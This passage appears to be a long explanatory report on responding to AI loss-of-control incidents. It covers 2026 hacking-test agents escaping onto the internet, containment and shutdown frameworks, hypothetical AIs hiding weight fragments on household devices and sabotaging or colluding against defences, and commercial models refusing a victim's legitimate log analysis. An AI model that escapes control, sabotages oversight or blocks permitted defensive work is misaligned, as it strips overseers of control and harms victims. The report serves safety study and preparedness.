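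Robert Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out before an incident what they can isolate without stopping their business, and what it would cost to do nothing. He thinks the teams that respond well are the ones that "did the governance work when it was boring". Guidance from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that operators who cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

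On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents during training and evaluation. The guidance covers present-day agents, although its title refers to "super intelligence". A recent executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

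The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if anyone directed it, including a hacker who planted commands for the agent to read. The definition therefore covers only cases where the agent departed from its task on its own. The July attack would qualify, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack but not to hack Hugging Face.

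The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitoring software that stops working or is tampered with. The policy on monitoring failures is especially useful because an agent that disabled its monitor would trigger a shutdown without staff having to prove that it had done anything else wrong.

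Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* describes what should happen once a misaligned agent is found. The developer stops the agent automatically and, if the incident is serious enough, suspends work with similar agents. It cancels any credentials the agent could have used, rebuilds the affected systems from verified copies, and searches for hidden ways back in. It also preserves the weights and logs for investigators. Before restarting, staff check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior managers have to be satisfied with the remaining risk.

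These checks might have prevented the failure of 8 July, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server the company had just rebuilt. But they mostly test the barriers around the model. If the model still has the tendency that caused the trouble, it will look for another gap as soon as it runs again. Eradication then requires the developer to retrain the model, restrict its work or retire it. Retraining is the cheapest of these and the hardest to verify, since it may remove the behaviour investigators saw without changing the goal behind it.

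The guidance is written mainly for the company that runs the agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. A victim cannot stop the runs or inspect the weights. It needs to know whose agents they are and which credentials they have taken, and Hugging Face waited about a week to find out. The agencies ask developers to report incidents to NIST and the NSA and to inform the public as early as feasible, but this is voluntary and only helps once the developer has noticed the incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general incident-response guide and may add a part on harmful malfunctions and unintended actions by AI, where advice to victims would fit naturally.

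### When copies are running elsewhere

Nobody has yet had to deal with an AI that has spread beyond its developer's reach and is resisting removal. The fullest framework for doing so is Gruetzemacher's, published in May 2026. It lists what an AI needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. An AI working independently of people on a global scale would need all five, though it might survive locally with fewer. Responders contain the AI by denying it these things.

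Gruetzemacher recommends different methods for accidents and adversaries. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another so quickly that nobody can intervene, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. Disconnecting the systems from one another stops this, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. They should also fail safe, so that a broken circuit-breaker disconnects the system.

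An adversary adapts to whatever responders do. One proposal for dealing with such an adversary is a series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised by more senior officials than the last. Responders would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The proposal also sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure the response would disrupt.

| Class | Example | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
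|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent in one data centre spreads malware, and its developer catches it | Automatic kill switch, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| 1 | Copies are running in many data centres | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Shutdown of computing clusters, disruption of networks |
| 2 | An AI embedded in vital infrastructure is about to take control from people | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic damage |

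The July attack belongs in Class 0, since two companies ended it by acting on their own systems. Gruetzemacher expects the step to Class 1 to be abrupt, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. He describes a short window just after an escape in which the AI is capable but still depends on a few computers that responders can identify. The critical detection point falls within that window for a team that can isolate a data centre but has no authority over anything larger.

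Under the same framework, responders should move up a class when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the stronger measures would cause. This rule limits the loss from waiting. Suppose a shutdown would cost £10 billion. If officials wait until the AI has done £10 billion of damage and then stop it at once, the total is £20 billion. With perfect foresight they would have acted immediately and paid £10 billion, so waiting has at most doubled the total. If the damage never reaches £10 billion, they were right not to shut the AI down.

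The rule works badly if a shutdown takes time. If the damage doubles every day and officials need three days to organise the shutdown, damage of £10 billion when they give the order will grow to £80 billion before the shutdown takes effect. To stop it at £10 billion, they would have to give the order at £1.25 billion. Officials therefore need to base their decision on how much damage the AI will have done by the time they can stop it, which is much harder to estimate and to defend in public.

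They would also have to decide whether they were facing an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell. The July agents resembled both. They worked around barriers as an adversary would, but they were trying to get a passing score, and some treated being locked out as a technical fault.

### Could anyone stop an AI worldwide?

If an AI had already spread across the world, a government might consider measures with worldwide reach. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

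The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can induce damaging voltages in electronics below. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so the attack could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable.

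Shutting down the internet would deny the AI a way to spread and to coordinate its copies. One method is to have the largest network companies withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. This could make most of the internet unreachable, but the companies would all have to act together, and many are outside the United States. Another method is to switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are based in the United States. However, other computers keep copies of the servers' information, so most lookups would still work for about a day. The AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

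The third method is physical disconnection. More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables, some still planned, connect the world's networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks that cutting every connection quickly enough would be physically impossible. He thinks an internet shutdown could at best slow or contain an AI. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

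Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Some programs might copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while others would hunt for it and delete it. The hunters would have an advantage, because their operators could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find. But a hunter independent enough to win might itself be hard to control. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

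Overall, he concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is essential. This conclusion is about very late responses. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he says are probably a critical part of any strategy. He also thinks governments would have better options if they agreed on them before a crisis. His findings therefore strengthen the case for acting while the AI is still in a few places, when responders may know much less about it.

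### Why removal is harder than containment

Containment can succeed while removal fails, as happened with the Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It began spreading through Windows machines in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, and infected millions of them. Every day the worm generated a list of web addresses and checked some of them for instructions from its creators. Microsoft and other organisations formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked those addresses before the creators could use them. When a later version of the worm raised the daily list from 250 addresses to 50,000, the group recruited the organisations that manage web addresses around the world to help.

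The Conficker Working Group largely prevented the worm's creators from using the infected machines, but it could not clean them, because they belonged to millions of people, many of whom did not know about the infection. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. The worm's creators had abandoned it by then, so the remaining copies did little harm. A misaligned AI would need no outside instructions, so any copy that ran again could resume the attack.

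Under the intruder's dilemma, defenders need to notice only one step of an AI's attack. Removal reverses this advantage, because the AI survives if they miss a single copy. If it has hidden 1,000 copies and defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.99% chance of finding each copy.

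For this reason Gruetzemacher insists that responders remove the threat before they lift containment. Otherwise the copies start running again when the power and networks come back, and the danger returns to roughly its original level. By then the public has already endured one shutdown and may face another, and the AI may have learned from its failed attempt. In July, key material left behind by earlier agents let later ones regain control of OpenAI's server.

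He imagines an AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on thousands of household devices. A small program on those devices monitors the news and reassembles the AI when it finds reports that governments are relaxing their emergency measures. The surest defence would be to keep those measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

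Conficker is a limited comparison because it could run on any ordinary computer, while a large AI model would need many of them working together. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or about 1,000 gigabytes. A home computer whose graphics card has 16 gigabytes of memory could load less than 2% of it at once. At least 63 such computers would have to share the work, and the AI would run very slowly because they would be passing data over home internet connections. Gruetzemacher concedes that the computing needs and delays in his example might be excessive.

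But storing a model is much easier than running it. The same 1,000 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary hard disk, so defenders are unlikely to find every dormant copy. They may have a better chance of stopping those copies from running, by monitoring the data centres that contain most of the suitable hardware. This would fail if the AI could rent a data centre's computers under a false name, or if a much smaller version of it were still dangerous. It would also become harder over time, since a model that needs 63 home computers to run today may need only a few in ten years. If monitoring did stop the copies from running, defenders could tolerate an incomplete clean-up, but they would have to keep monitoring.

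### Why officials may wait too long

Most of the stronger measures hurt the public as well as the AI. Shops may run out of food if the networks go down for several days, and people who depend on medical equipment may die if the power goes out. An official who orders a shutdown is certain to cause harm, to prevent a larger harm that might never have happened. If the shutdown works, nobody will see the catastrophe it prevented, so the official has strong reasons to wait for more evidence.

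Suppose a national shutdown in response to an alarm costs £30 billion whether or not the alarm is real, and would prevent £100 billion of damage if it is. Officials should order the shutdown if they think the alarm has more than a 30% chance of being real. They think their alarm system is equally likely to be good, with 80% of its alarms real, or bad, with 20% real. The first alarm therefore has a 50% chance of being real, so they order the shutdown.

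If that alarm is false, they have reason to think the alarm system is unreliable, and the chance that the next alarm is real falls to 32%. That is just high enough for them to order another shutdown. If the second alarm is also false, the chance that the third is real falls to about 24%, and they do nothing. Each of these decisions is rational, but the third alarm may be real, so an AI that could cause two false alarms would gain time.

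Real officials might lose confidence sooner, because voters would remember the two pointless shutdowns. The studies of power-station and ship operators that Axelsson cited also suggest that people stop trusting a warning device that is often wrong, although a government deciding on a national shutdown is in a very different position. Automatic circuit-breakers avoid the delay because nobody has to authorise them. But Gruetzemacher thinks they are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

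Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful. If backup supplies of food, medicine and power cut the cost in the example from £30 billion to £20 billion, officials would need only a 20% chance that an alarm was real, so they would act on the third alarm as well. He suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says no government has acted on their work. The supplies would also help in many other disasters, and they might deter a misaligned AI by giving it more reason to expect people to go through with a shutdown.

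On this argument, resilience is part of the response, because officials will switch off only what people can live without. But a shutdown works only if it disrupts the AI more than it harms people. Many data centres have their own generators, so cutting off a region's electricity could black out homes days before it stopped the computers. Backup supplies for the public are therefore most useful when authorities can also disconnect particular data centres.

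### Who has a plan?

Researchers have written several emergency plans, mostly since 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, concentrates on readiness within organisations and cooperation between them, according to Gruetzemacher. He describes a "playbook" from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, as thorough and more specific. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed analysing these threats by asking whether an AI is misaligned, whether it accepts correction and how much power it has. It has also studied gaps in the UK government's arrangements. No real emergency has tested any of these proposals.

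RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. They had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A central need was to work out who or what was responsible, a problem Hugging Face also had nine months later.

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to be able to restrict, slow or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors, or caused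 ten deaths or $100 million of damage without anyone intending it. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out.

The bill addresses authority and some of the cost. Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). That is at most $7.3 billion a year, so a developer earning more than this from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the government is very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. His point about speed is a good one for an attack that lasts hours, but it is weaker for copies that keep running for weeks.

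The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers companies that offer a model to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, but most of the July agents ran on an unreleased research model. It also excludes structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). October's voluntary practices cover training and testing, but no official can enforce them.

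In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed a separate bill in September that would also require kill switches. He wants the companies to control them, and told lawmakers not to put "any government in charge of the kill switch", FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports. The companies know their systems best, but they would also lose the most revenue by stopping them. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the bill quickly (Mark, 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*).

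That headline did not apply to the House bill, which was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democrats' caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats in January. Otherwise, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for rules on advanced AI but calls the timing uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress and a Republican will still be president.

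## Does the defence hold if it depends on AI itself?

At one minute each, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face got through them in hours by having AI do most of the reading, and concluded that anyone defending an online platform now has to use AI to keep pace. People are also too slow to stop the fastest attacks, so AI will have to do much of the watching and responding.

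A defence that depends on AI is only as trustworthy as that AI. An AI that sorts alerts decides which ones people see, and an AI with the power to disconnect computers can also leave an intruder connected. If the AI is misaligned, its owners may be worse off than with slow human guards, because they will wrongly believe they are protected.

### If both sides have AI

The best-known argument that AI will strengthen the defenders is a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, an American company races against China and builds a misaligned AI that both the company and the government trust. That AI eventually controls the world under the name Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, and drones kill the few survivors.

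In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument, but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, but people's defences stay roughly where they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

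Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 people, each would then infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that can recognise unfamiliar viruses would also make a secret release much harder. Buterin admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

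Buterin is equally hopeful about software. He expects attackers with superhuman tools for finding flaws to discover plenty at first, but once developers have the same tools, they can check their code before releasing it. He thinks flaws will remain in unimportant programs, and in cases where people cannot specify exactly what they want a program to do, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He concedes that most security experts are less optimistic, but argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be far weaker than the scenario assumes.

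An AI might also talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. This AI could be slightly less capable than the persuader, because the persuader would have to outwit the person and their AI together. He doubts that everyone could have one in time, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most.

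He says all of this depends on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

Most of what Buterin recommends, such as air filters and secure code, is hardening. He says he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". His essay therefore offers little support for replacing hardening with detection and response, but it does support the hope that AI could help people fix far more weaknesses than they could alone.

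### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes to Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and he suspects that a real attack would be messier than the one in his own scenario. He is less keen on relying on protective measures, and points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour.

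His main objection is that misaligned AI would do much of the preparing. In the scenario, nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, and by 2029 their misaligned AIs do almost all advanced research. The AI planning the attack therefore also designs the equipment meant to stop it, and no trustworthy company is left to make a loyal AI for people's devices.

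In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that if one defensive technology stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. By Buterin's figures, sabotaging one measure might be enough. If the air filters did not work against the disease that the AI released, the remaining measures would cut its spread by a factor of 4.5 instead of 18. Each patient would infect more than three others, and the epidemic would grow even if the tests and medicines worked perfectly.

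Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought the AI's sabotage might be detected. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. People would then disagree about whether the omission meant anything. Similarly, he said, outsiders might want OpenAI to adopt stronger checks on its own power, but the company can decline without giving anyone proof of bad intentions.

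Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pointed out that OpenAI would probably yield if the government and most of society pressed it. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if a company's whole staff distrusted its AI. He had imagined a company whose leaders trust the AI, though perhaps a few junior employees do not. So the AI could get away with this kind of sabotage mainly because the people in charge trusted it. The incidents of 2026 make such trust less likely, since they have given every large developer a reason to doubt its own models.

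A trustworthy rival might still arrive too late. Kokotajlo fears a misaligned AI with a six-month lead would win, either by thinking of an attack the defenders had missed or by sabotaging their work. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson considers six months short compared with the years it takes to build factories and equipment. His point is stronger for an attack that needs an army of robots than for one that uses existing computers and power stations.

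Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that even without sabotage, people often fail to build defences they have the technology for. By July 2025 there were reports of chatbots drawing some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk those users out of them.

### Would any capable AI stay on the defenders' side?

Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and Kokotajlo agrees that it would be dangerous to build a single dominant AI and hope that it is aligned. They disagree about whether, at the time of an attack, any highly capable AI would still be trustworthy and independent of the attacker.

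Having many developers does less to improve the odds that at least one builds a trustworthy AI if their failures are correlated. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of success. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. Demski doubts that they are independent, because the companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that a flaw in the common method makes every system misaligned, and that otherwise each company has a 60% chance of success. Each company's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49%. Even a hundred companies could not raise it above 50%, just as adding detectors stops helping when they share a blind spot. People would also have to work out which AI was trustworthy.

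Misaligned AIs with different goals could still cooperate. Finnveden thinks that several of them might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of three such AIs might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of all future resources, instead of the third it would get by siding with them.

Suppose the three AIs would have a 90% chance of succeeding if they worked together. Joining the takeover is then worth an average of 30% of future resources to each (0.9 × ⅓). If people offer an AI 80%, that is worth more than joining if the AI thinks there is at least a 38% chance that people will win with its help and keep their promise. If people offered only 20%, an AI that wanted as much as possible would refuse even if it trusted them completely.

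Finnveden doubts that people would make a large enough offer, or that they could tell which AI to believe once the AIs began accusing one another. Davidson is more hopeful, because some AIs might be satisfied with a modest payment and people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. AIs that are willing to lie and break the law to seize power have less reason to believe one another. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, answers that people could not enforce any bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them.

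Nobody has evidence about how superintelligent systems would bargain. Defenders relied on AI in two investigations in 2026, and both investigations had problems for much more ordinary reasons.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

AI that sorts security alerts helped expose the July attack on Hugging Face, although it connected the signals late. Staff then submitted the attackers' commands and malicious code to leading commercial models to find out what the attackers had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, these models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defence from attack.

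OpenAI's agents would break into a company because OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test, but the victim's AI would not read the evidence. This is a problem for Buterin's argument, which assumes that defenders can use the best AI available. In this case the defenders could not use it when they needed it, even though its makers had no hostile intent.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

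The refusals had a reason, since attackers have tricked models into helping them by posing as defenders, as CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues in the same article that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. One compromise is to give vetted defenders fuller access. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes, SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. These programmes help only organisations that have joined before they need the access. Hugging Face says that its experience is no argument against safeguards, and advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model that they can run themselves.

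Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers. A victim that used it to analyse the logs would have unknowingly relied on the same model as the attackers. There is no evidence that the model would have concealed what its copies did, but the victim would have had no particular reason to check. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which came from a different company, so its analysis was independent of the attackers' model largely by accident.

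Even a fast and honest AI investigator can have trouble reading the logs that AI agents leave behind. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says that the logs in the Hugging Face case were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. Hugging Face could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This took more work than deleting a few suspicious files, but the company's safety then did not depend on the AI having read every log correctly.

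### The incident Anthropic missed

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. In each case, a model taking a hacking test had reached the real internet through a set-up error and broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

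Detection by AI was only partly successful here. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering files for METR's upcoming investigation, and found a fourth break-in among them.

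That break-in happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, and then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. The model eventually broke into somebody else's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and could have missed problems because of a blind spot they share.

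Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the first search deliberately left out a break-in to protect anyone. It reported three others, including the one Anthropic considers most worrying. An AI reviewer can also make an honest mistake. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on that case, the monitor accepted the attacking model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. But in July, Anthropic could not have told an honest oversight from a deliberate omission by looking at the results, because either would have produced the same list of three incidents.

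The two investigations suggest that AI can do in hours or days what people could not do in weeks, and that it can fail defenders without turning against them, because of a safeguard, a hasty search or a persuasive mistake. They provide little evidence about whether more capable systems would collude, because no AI working for the defenders had to choose between them and another AI. OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that they also left messages on ten outside websites, but those agents were all trying to pass the same test.

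## What if a single success cannot be undone?

The break-in that Anthropic's first search missed did limited damage. Defenders who rely on detection, response and recovery will make many mistakes of this kind and can usually recover from them. But nobody could correct a mistake that led to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### How long does recovery take?

Organisations sometimes recover quickly from very destructive attacks. In June 2017 the malware NotPetya wiped computers throughout Maersk, a Danish shipping company. Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as the company's chairman recounted in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Maersk ran essentially without computers during that time, but its business volume fell by only 20%, Supply Chain Dive reports. But Adam Banks, then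 Maersk's head of information security, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that the business took three months to come fully back online, and that the attack and recovery cost $700 million.

Maersk was also lucky. It had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may log on and what they may use. Each could stand in for the others, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once (Bekker, 2018). NotPetya wiped every one except a server that a power cut had already taken offline. Bekker places that server in Ghana, while Banks says it was in Lagos and that the company jet collected its hard drive there. Banks thinks the drive saved up to four weeks. NotPetya spread automatically and missed a machine that happened to be off, but an intelligent attacker could have waited for it to come back.

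Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations and customers, can take years to replace if a storm or physical attack destroys them. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 of each design, according to Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, so a utility can rarely borrow one from a neighbour. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at around 50 weeks in 2021. By early 2026 the wait for one that connects a power station to the grid had passed 160 weeks, ColoradoBiz reports, and analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Waits have grown partly because data centres compete for the same equipment, so the growth of AI is making the grid slower to repair.

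A utility that loses one transformer might persuade the government to move it to the front of the queue for a replacement. That would help much less if an attacker had destroyed transformers across a whole country, since factories can build only a limited number each year. Spares in a warehouse would help a great deal, so whether a blackout lasts weeks or years depends partly on what people bought beforehand.

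No preparation can reverse extinction or, by definition, a permanent loss of control. The copying of model weights is harder to classify. Defenders cannot undo it, just as Capita could not make its stolen records secret again, but they may still be able to keep a copy from running. It makes sense to treat the copying as irreversible and the damage that follows as something responders can still limit, though the effort may last years and grow more expensive. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments to strengthen the protection of weights and developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment.

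### Learning from failure requires surviving it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people cannot learn to survive a superhuman AI by trial and error. Developers can study a weak AI that misbehaves and improve the next one, but if an AI able to kill everyone misbehaves, nobody may be left to study it. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly distinguishes failures that people can observe from failures that kill the observer. Even if AI improves gradually, the lessons from weaker systems would have to hold the first time developers apply them to a system able to kill everyone.

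A recovery plan does not remove this problem, because a failure can destroy whatever the plan depends on. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, an American probe that landed on Mars. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could not receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact. Maersk nearly lost its means of recovery too, when all but one of the servers it needed to restore the rest were lost.

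Yudkowsky's other main example is the fall of France in 1940. France had fortified most of its borders but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its commanders expected an invading army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In Schwartau's terms, they overestimated P. The German army got through before the French could respond adequately, and France could not refight the campaign using what it had learned.

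Other AI safety researchers put more weight on what people can learn beforehand. In remarks quoted in the discussion under *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano expects experiments and failures to teach developers a lot about making AI safe. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and Joe Carlsmith adds that people might catch an AI attempting to take over. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from early failures, but doubts that they will learn enough. The July attack's lessons about detection, for example, came from agents that were not hiding from people.

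The non-review also objects to the idea of a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. It says that experience with AI so far does not suggest one, and that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not all the times they worked. But experience so far would look much the same if such a threshold existed, because nobody could write a review after it was crossed.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the non-profit Evitable, takes the argument further. In an essay on how societies could become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026) writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Stored food would be useless if everyone died, but it could make extinction less likely if having it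 made officials more willing to shut down data centres in time. Krueger's argument is therefore a good reason not to replace prevention with resilience, but a weaker reason to neglect resilience.

### The point of no return

People may lose the ability to recover well before they see any disaster. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo calls this the point of no return, the day when people who want to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers are about to build and release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of powerful positions. In a third, persuasive AI has made public debate so hostile that no government will take the danger seriously.

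None of these situations would set off an alarm in a security operations centre, because no AI would have broken into anything. The critical detection point might be a political decision made years before an AI held any power, which nobody thought of as a security matter. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo suggests that it could also be the day an AI finishes training, and that people would probably lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

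His concept is easier to accept than to use, because people living through such a decline could not tell whether they had passed the point, and someone who wrongly believed they had might give up too early. Two of his examples also describe political obstacles, which a frightening incident could weaken. These might still count as "extremely costly" rather than "impossible".

### What happens after a near miss?

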